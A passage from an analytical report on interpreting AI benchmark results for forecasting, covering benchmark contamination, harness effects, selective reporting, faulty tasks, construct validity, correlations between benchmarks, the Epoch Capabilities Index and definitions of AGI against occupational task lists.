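The bigger surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post on forecasting, reports that the probability on Metaculus' question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) rose from 30% before that match to 90% after it. A result expected with 30% probability can raise a forecast by a factor of at most about 3.3. The true limit was probably higher, because the question covered any program and the whole of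 2016, while the news was about one program in January. Someone who had taken in the January news had little left to learn in March, but someone who had missed it could reasonably update on both results at once, by a factor of about five.

Go players' expectations were very different from those of the forecasting crowds. In a January 2016 poll reproduced in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, a thread on a Go forum, 71% thought Lee would win. Lynn, of the University of British Columbia, wrote during the match that the top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. One user of Good Judgment Open lowered their forecast of an AlphaGo win to 5%, arguing that Lee was much stronger than Fan Hui, who had won two games against AlphaGo.

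For that user the ceiling was a factor of 20. But the user had most reason to revise their belief about how fast Go programs were improving. The victory was strong evidence about that, and much weaker evidence about whether a machine could run an office. A surprised expert should also consider that hundreds of other people were not surprised, since the surprise may have come from a gap in the expert's own knowledge.

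After Lee had lost the first two games to AlphaGo, the 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance of winning at least one. He won the fourth, as Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) recounts. By the crowd's forecasts, this win was more surprising than AlphaGo's victory in the match, and it made AlphaGo look weaker. But it was a poor guide to the future, since AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human a year later.

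### Good scores without wide ability

The probability of a good score when H is false depends on how many other ways there are to get one. The developer may have trained the model for that kind of test, or the answers may have leaked into the training data. The harness may suit the model unusually well. The tasks may be faulty or the marking lenient, and the public may hear only about the best of many results.

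Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if H is false, the score has a probability of 0.1 when none of these explanations applies and 0.85 when at least one does. The forecaster also thinks there is a 40% chance that at least one applies. The overall probability of the score if H is false is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.4. This is the middle row of the table, so the forecast rises to 20%. An audit that ruled out all of these explanations would raise the forecast to 50% for the same score.

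Training aimed at a kind of test is often what customers want. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as combining better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, the professional benchmark on which Fable 5 did badly, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On LifeSciBench, a science benchmark, Astra scored 60.3% and Sol 59.9%. Targeted training would produce uneven gains like these, though they could have other causes. A firm that needs the targeted work done can take the 41.4% at face value, but it should expect less improvement on work that OpenAI didn't train for.

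Leaks are hard to prevent when the tasks come from public material. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. Its change passes if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. OpenAI built this version in 2024, after three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

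OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both the problem and the fix when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning identified the later version of the software that introduced it.

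OpenAI concluded that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the problems in training. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model that can recite some of the fixes when prompted may still have solved most problems without recalling them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retire a benchmark that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, but it also published the evidence against its own model.

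A developer may also have legitimate access to the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 mathematics problems at the core of FrontierMath, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but a held-out set. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch can't share them with anyone else without OpenAI's permission, yet Anthropic's Fable 5 was top of the FrontierMath leaderboards in June 2026, so a company without access did at least as well as OpenAI.

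The choice of harness can change a score a lot even when the model and the tasks stay the same. The ARC-AGI-3 tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. That harness kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories instead of losing them. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness but only 35.2% in the Standard harness.

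OpenAI's results table lists Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that it had repeated the comparison without saying so. On that harness, the score still rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, but a harness with the features customers have is better for judging what a customer could get done, and OpenAI says its changes weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% score is also hard to explain as luck or brute force. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their moves. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, whereas ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that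 solved the games might need many more moves than people do. A result that surprises a test's designers can justify a larger change in a forecast than another near-perfect score on the old puzzles. How much larger is less clear, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself declines to call Astra AGI.

### Passing a test and satisfying a reviewer

Automated tests check only what somebody thought to check, so, like the automated judge of the freelance projects, they can pass work that a client or colleague would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured this gap in programming. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR paid four maintainers, who decide what to merge, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers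 didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a colleague could fix, but others broke other code or failed to fix the reported bug.

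METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be out of date. METR also found that the maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

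The study rules out reading a score of 60% as "can deal with 60% of a project's reported faults". In terms of Bayes' rule, lenient marking makes a high score more likely for a system that can't yet do the job.

### The best of many results

Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and it takes a test of 43 questions, the number in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Luck alone will put its score below 42% or above 58% about one time in three. If the developer runs the test six times and publishes the best score, the published score will average about 60%.

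OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which can lead to this error, although runs at different settings aren't simple repeats. The selection hardly mattered on ARC-AGI-3, because Astra's six scores in the Provider Adapter harness were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. Selection can matter more when a model gets several attempts at each task. On SRE-Bench, where the task is to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The 99.2% may matter to someone who can easily check an answer, but someone who can't tell which of four answers is right should use the 88.0%.

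Readers can unknowingly select the strongest results by reading only the start of an announcement. OpenAI's announcement of Astra begins with three of the best scores, 98%, 99.9% and 100%. A table further down lists about 40 results, including the 41.4% on AutomationBench and several tests on which a competitor's model did better.

Individual feats are harder still to assess, because often nobody knows how many attempts failed. Paul Erdős left many unsolved mathematical problems, and people now announce AI solutions to some of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that outsiders can learn little about which problems people tried, which models and harnesses they used, and how much computing they used. If an AI had a 1% chance of solving each of 300 problems, it would have a 95% chance of solving at least one, and that success would make the news. The solution would be real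 mathematics, but the AI's chance on the next problem would still be 1%. Epoch's benchmark uses a fixed list of 68 problems, so failures count too.

### Scores that are too low

Faulty tasks don't always inflate a model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), with its companion set of easier problems. Epoch had dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and 338 problems remained.

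Errors in a benchmark's questions can hide a model's ability. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public sample problem was misstated, and several models had correctly answered the misstated version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's summary of the correction, reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. But a model that scored higher on the corrected set than on the old one had not itself improved. Anyone who had used the old scores as evidence that AI was weak at advanced mathematics was relying partly on errors in the questions.

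SWE-bench Verified had this problem too, alongside the leaks. OpenAI selected 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function with a name the description never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. About 82 problems had serious faults, which is at least 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at between 5% and 10%.

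METR's reviewers found much less of this. Of 27 problems where AI changes had failed the tests, they found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. The findings are compatible because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected one that a model wrote. OpenAI had also chosen the problems that o3 had the most trouble with. Leaks raise scores and strict tests lower them, so nobody can tell from the published score alone whether it was too high or too low, or by how much.

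OpenAI recommended that developers move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a human check found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and engineers found them in 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that unfinished work could pass.

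The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole set. It could have passed some because their tests were thin and others because it knew the original fixes.

A poor setup can hide far more ability than a few bad questions can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company found when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, and Sol's score on the public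 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to make weaknesses visible and comparisons fair, and OpenAI naturally prefers settings that suit its models. But the model was the same before and after, and a forecaster who took the low score as a measure of what Sol could learn would have badly underestimated it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a more extreme claim, that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official list. Strands Agents is advertising its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, better harnesses explain much more of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores than better models do.

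Weak elicitation moves the likelihood ratio for a failure closer to 1, just as leaks do for a success. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do a certain kind of office work. It then fails a test that a capable system would fail 10% of the time and an incapable one 90% of the time, so the forecast drops to 10%. But if there was a 30% chance that the setup was so bad that a capable system would fail 90% of the time, the overall probability that a capable system fails is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the forecast drops only to about 27%.

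### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A clean test with a fair harness can still be a poor measure of the ability it targets. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a small language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

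About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but researchers disagree on nearly half of those definitions. Only 53.4% presented any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A little under a third of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, the comparison that someone forecasting paid work most needs.

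The way designers collect questions can make a test a poor measure of the ability they care about. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score won't predict how it copes with awkward numbers. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but people go wrong when they treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

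The review covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two of its experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A benchmark may also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was.

When a test's validity is in doubt, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, because success and failure both depend on things other than the ability in question. A forecaster who dismisses a high score on such a test as meaningless can't treat a low score as proof that AI is far from doing the work.

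## How far success on one test predicts success on others

Even a valid test measures only some abilities, and paid work calls for many. Researchers who compare large numbers of language models find that those that do better than the rest on one test usually do better on other tests too. A score on one test is therefore some guide to scores on others, even though Fable 5 scored very high in mathematics and low on office tasks.

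A correlation, written r, measures how closely models' scores on two tests rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no such pattern.

### The one-factor model

Psychologists explain correlations between mental tests with the general factor, and the simplest version of the idea also works for AI models. It divides every score into two parts:

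score = loading × general ability + a part specific to the test

Scores and general ability are measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, from the average of all the models compared. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of models are more than two standard deviations above average. The loading is how closely a test tracks general ability. The specific part covers everything that helps or hurts a model on that test alone, such as special training, an awkward answer format or luck.

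If the specific parts of two tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings on the shared factor. Two tests with loadings of 0.89 correlate at 0.79, and two with loadings of 0.69 correlate at 0.48.

A forecaster can predict a model's score on one test from its score on another using only the correlation between them, r, without the loadings. If the model is z standard deviations above average on the first test, the best guess for the second is r × z standard deviations above average. Scores will scatter around that guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The guess is closer to average than the first score because a very high score usually comes partly from factors specific to that test, which don't carry over.

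The table applies this to a model that is two standard deviations above average on the first test.

| Correlation | Expected score on the second test | Spread around it | Chance of scoring below +1 | Chance of scoring below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | +1.86 | 0.37 | 1% | almost none |
| 0.79 | +1.58 | 0.61 | 17% | 0.5% |
| 0.48 | +0.96 | 0.88 | 52% | 14% |
| 0.11 | +0.22 | 0.99 | 78% | 41% |

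If the correlation between two tests is 0.79, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on the first has about a one in six chance of scoring less than one standard deviation above average on the second. If the correlation is 0.48, the chance is about one in two. These estimates are rough because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, and benchmark scores often bunch up near 0% or 100%.

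The same discount applies to bad results. At a correlation of 0.79, a model that scores two standard deviations below average on one test should score about 1.58 standard deviations below average on the other, so expecting an equally bad second result would be too pessimistic.

### Correlations among language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure these correlations, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the team interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word of a text, accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, as the team expected with so few models.

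In one study, some of the models had instruction tuning, which is extra training in answering questions and following instructions. Those models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). So a change to a model may improve one ability and damage another, even when the two abilities go together on average.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They had started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

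In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. The general factor is stronger in models, but part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and luck affects long tests less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also very similar. All used text, none measured spatial ability, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence.

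The researchers expected the scores to fall into four groups matching a standard theory of human abilities, but they could not get that structure to fit. Besides the general factor, they found only one smaller factor, for knowledge and reading.

Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in their networks, tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of 0.54. The factor may therefore partly measure size. If large models are better at nearly everything, two tests will correlate in any collection that mixes large and small models, even if the tests have little else in common.

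*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compared the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two sets that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between questions about sport and puzzles about who is lying. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative.

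A forecaster who knows nothing about a model except its score on one test can use the higher of the two averages. A forecaster who already expected the model to do well because it was very large has learned only how far it beat that expectation. That forecaster should use the lower average, which describes how well such surprises carry over to other tests.

Kearns also found that the number of factors depends on the method. A standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share. When Kearns instead assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, two factors appeared, accounting for 41% and 37%. Adding the models' size to that analysis hardly changed the split. The correlations themselves are therefore a safer basis for forecasts than the claim that AI has one general ability, or two.

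### Do tests of work measure something separate?

None of these studies included tests that resemble paid work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model itself in a single harness. The data, from 6 July 2026, cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations. Each configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results depend on those.

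Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic. GDPval tests professional assignments, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests command-line tasks. In the other two, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent uses software tools to deal with a simulated customer while following a company's rules. The remaining eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, physics, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

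The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. This is strong evidence that academic benchmark scores are at least somewhat predictive of performance on work-like tasks.

Before collecting the data, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and what would count as support for each. The table has five rows because the second hypothesis had two parts. R² is the share of the variation in one variable that another accounts for.

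| Hypothesis | Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variation | 74.5% | Passed |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505 | Passed |
| Adjusting for release date shrinks it | By at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor after adjusting for date | None | Failed |
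| Several factors predict an economic benchmark better than a single index | A gain clearly above zero, on most of the four benchmarks | A small gain, clear on three | Passed with linear methods |

The near miss in the third row matters little. The margin of error ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no shrinkage to a great deal. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points, which would have met the 15-point requirement. Zhu also admits to having set that requirement after misreading Kearns's results.

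The failure in the fourth row is more informative. Zhu compared the real scores with random numbers and kept a factor only if it accounted for more variation than chance would produce. In the unadjusted scores, the first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks, where chance would rarely give more than 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below the chance level of 1.57. After adjusting the scores for date, Zhu again found only one factor to keep.

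When Zhu made the analysis produce three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. But that factor wasn't specific to paid work, since a test of general knowledge that penalises wrong answers had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than τ³-Banking's 0.54 or τ²-Bench's 0.50. With only 96 configurations, Zhu could also have missed a real but modest difference between academic and work-like ability.

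### Predicting a hidden score

The last row of the table is closest to a forecaster's task. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Its typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with about 0.61 when predicting from a single test that correlates at 0.79 with the hidden one. The models' release date, size and similar facts alone accounted for 46% of the variation.

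Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure from 77% to 81%. This small gain appeared with two kinds of linear regression, which fitted best. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average. The gain was about as large for non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to work.

The first of the three factors, used alone, accounted for only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores, which fits poorly with the idea of a general factor. Zhu notes that the method doesn't determine this factor's direction very well. A plain average was a much better predictor.

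Some models did much better or worse than their other results predicted. xAI's Grok 4.3, with reasoning switched off, scored 1.14 standard deviations better on GDPval than predicted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among those that did much worse.

Each prediction behind the 77% used 11 benchmarks that included the other three economic ones, so someone who has seen only mathematics and science scores has less evidence. Zhu says that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. The high correlations between academic and economic benchmarks suggest that predictions would still be fairly good without them.

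### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average of scores is easy to calculate if every model has taken the same tests. Over several years that is impossible, because old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

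score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%.

This method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model C only a hard one, and model B both. B's two scores indicate how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be compared. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

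Their formula assumes that AI models have only one kind of capability. They say this isn't true and that they chose the formula for simplicity. It still fits quite well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. This is an easier task than Zhu's, though, because the formula had already been fitted to those scores.

Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI later abandoned, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. In the one-factor model, that would mean the companies had raised different specific parts of their models' scores.

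The team also checked the index against METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than always guessing the average. Forecasters should normally use a composite rather than one famous score when both are available.

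The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

At the start of September 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's index with a score of 162.5 (90% range 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, Claude Opus 5 had 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 161.1. These scores were all well inside that range, so the index could not be used to tell which of the four was best. The highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. The leaders were also close on Artificial Analysis's composite, which uses a different scale. Later in September, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied on it at 53,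 with Fable 5 at 50.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. These results may not be independent evidence of a general speedup, because developers were turning to reasoning models at the time and both measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that are easy to check. If the new training helped most with such tasks, both measures would have accelerated more than ability at ordinary work did.

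### Better than other models, but not good enough

Fable 5 led Epoch's index in the same summer that human judges accepted only 15.8% of its freelance projects. A model can lead one test and still score low on a correlated one, because correlation depends on how models compare with one another. Halving every model's score on a work test would not change that test's correlations with other tests.

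In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average score on a test of miscellaneous knowledge was 51%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a model two standard deviations above average would get about 91%. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average on GSM8K was 18%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. The model's expected GSM8K score is therefore 18 + 0.71 × 2 × 21, or about 48%. It would be far better at school mathematics than most models of early 2024 but would still get about half the problems wrong.

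Language models can have a stronger general factor than people and yet seem much more uneven, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while the unevenness appears when they are compared with people. Fable 5 may be far ahead of the average model in both mathematics and office work, but compared with people it is extraordinary at mathematics and unreliable at office work. To judge from a model's relative standing whether it can do paid work, a forecaster needs to know what the average model scores on that work and what score a client would accept.

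All of Zhu's benchmarks also run on a computer, and even the customers are simulated. The correlations therefore don't show whether a model that does well on these tests would also be good at calming an angry customer in a shop or supervising a building site. Tasks that every model fails can't contribute to the correlations either, because their scores don't differ. The average of 0.79 describes only tasks on which some models have begun to succeed, and the correlation may be different for work that no model can do yet.

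### Progress over time and training for one test

Newer models are better than older ones at most things, which creates correlations between test scores, just as differences in model size do. If scores on two tests each had a correlation of 0.7 with release date, and the tests had nothing else in common, the scores would still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

This shared trend is useful for long-range forecasts. Newer models are built with more computing power, better data and improved training methods. If these keep raising scores across tests, rising mathematics scores are a reasonable sign that models will get better at office work too. Zhu similarly argues that the part of the scores that follows release date contains real progress. But a forecaster who expected this progress has already included it in the forecast.

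A new model's score adds information about how far the model beat others of its time. If two tests correlate at 0.79 overall and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, then the correlation among models released at the same time is only about 0.59. The exact figure depends on assumptions about the individual tests, but the correlation is lower than the overall one either way.

Comparing only the best models has a similar effect. These studies include many weak models, and much of the correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong ones. If the leading models' scores on the first test are half as spread out as those of the whole collection, a correlation of 0.79 drops to about 0.54, even though the tests are the same. So the index is useful for distinguishing a leading model from one released two years earlier, but much less useful for predicting which of this month's leading models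 will do better at bookkeeping.

A developer can also break the pattern by training a model for a particular test. The correlations come from models as developers normally build them, so they don't show what happens when someone pushes up a single score. Suppose an average model practices one kind of task intensively and rises to two standard deviations above average on it. With a correlation of 0.79, the formula predicts +1.58 on another test. If the practice raised only the specific part of the score, the right prediction is 0. If the model would instead have been at +1 without the practice, the right prediction is +0.79.

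## The tasks that make up paid work

Correlations between tests cover only the tasks that have tests. To judge how strongly a good score indicates general economic competence, a forecaster also needs to know what work employers pay people to do and how much of it the tests cover.

An agent with general economic competence would have to handle whole assignments in most kinds of work, from working out what a client wants to delivering something worth paying for. People define this standard differently, so a system could meet one definition while falling far short of another.

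### Definitions based on work and on abilities

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether physical work counts. The definition also requires more than general economic competence. A system that did most paid tasks slightly worse than people, at a tenth of the price, could take over a great deal of work without outperforming anyone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles are less about a future AGI and more about the present.

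*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much stricter definition of AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if they improve by using AI. A system that surpassed the best lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it were mediocre at one office occupation. The experts' median date for AGI in this sense, assuming it comes before 2100, is 2050. AI would probably be able to do most office work earlier than that, because that is a much lower bar.

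*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from mental abilities instead. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten broad abilities, each weighted at 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. These scores date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to the newest models.

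An average can hide a score of zero in one domain. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares ways of combining the scores. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together), GPT-5 would get 0% instead of 57%, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. Which figure is the better guide to a particular job depends on whether the job needs the missing ability.

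Hendrycks and colleagues' score leaves out physical skills and most of the specialised know-how that employers pay for, and they don't offer it as a forecast of automation. A system could score 100% and still have a lot to learn before it could do most jobs, just as a well-educated adult can't audit a bank or design a bridge without training. A system with a bad memory could also earn a lot of money from short, well-defined tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, adds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. It isn't enough for an assistant who has to notice, without being asked, that two meetings clash.

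### One occupation, task by task

O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, is the usual starting point for listing what workers do. It has 1,016 occupational titles and detailed data on 923 of them. It links more than 19,000 descriptions of single tasks to about 2,000 detailed activities, which it groups into 325 broader activities and then into 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information".

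O*NET OnLine's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* describes an occupation that employed 1,944,000 Americans in 2024 and had a median wage of $47,540 in 2025. The table sorts 30 of the occupation's tasks by how well current agent benchmarks test them.

| Benchmarks test it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Mostly (11) | Entering information in databases; using office software; filing; keeping calendars; writing letters, notes and reports; completing forms; attaching files to letters that need a reply; searching for information; checking other people's spelling and formatting; preparing flyers and invitations; maintaining websites |
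| Partly (10) | Answering the telephone; running email and passing on information; booking and confirming appointments; dealing with incoming mail; ordering and handing out supplies; payroll; taking in and paying out money; serving customers; reserving travel and meeting rooms; mailing newsletters |
| Hardly (9) | Greeting visitors; operating equipment and arranging repairs; making copies; learning new office technology; helping staff with computers; setting procedures and tracking clerical work; supervising and training clerical staff; managing projects and committee work; coordinating conferences and events |

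Benchmarks such as OfficeBench, which covers several office applications, and OSWorld, which uses a real computer desktop, include tasks like those in the first row. For tasks in the second row, a benchmark typically tests only the clerical part. In TravelPlanner, for example, the agent plans a trip, but a secretary also has to book it and rebook it when a meeting moves. τ²-Bench tests customer service, but with simulated customers.

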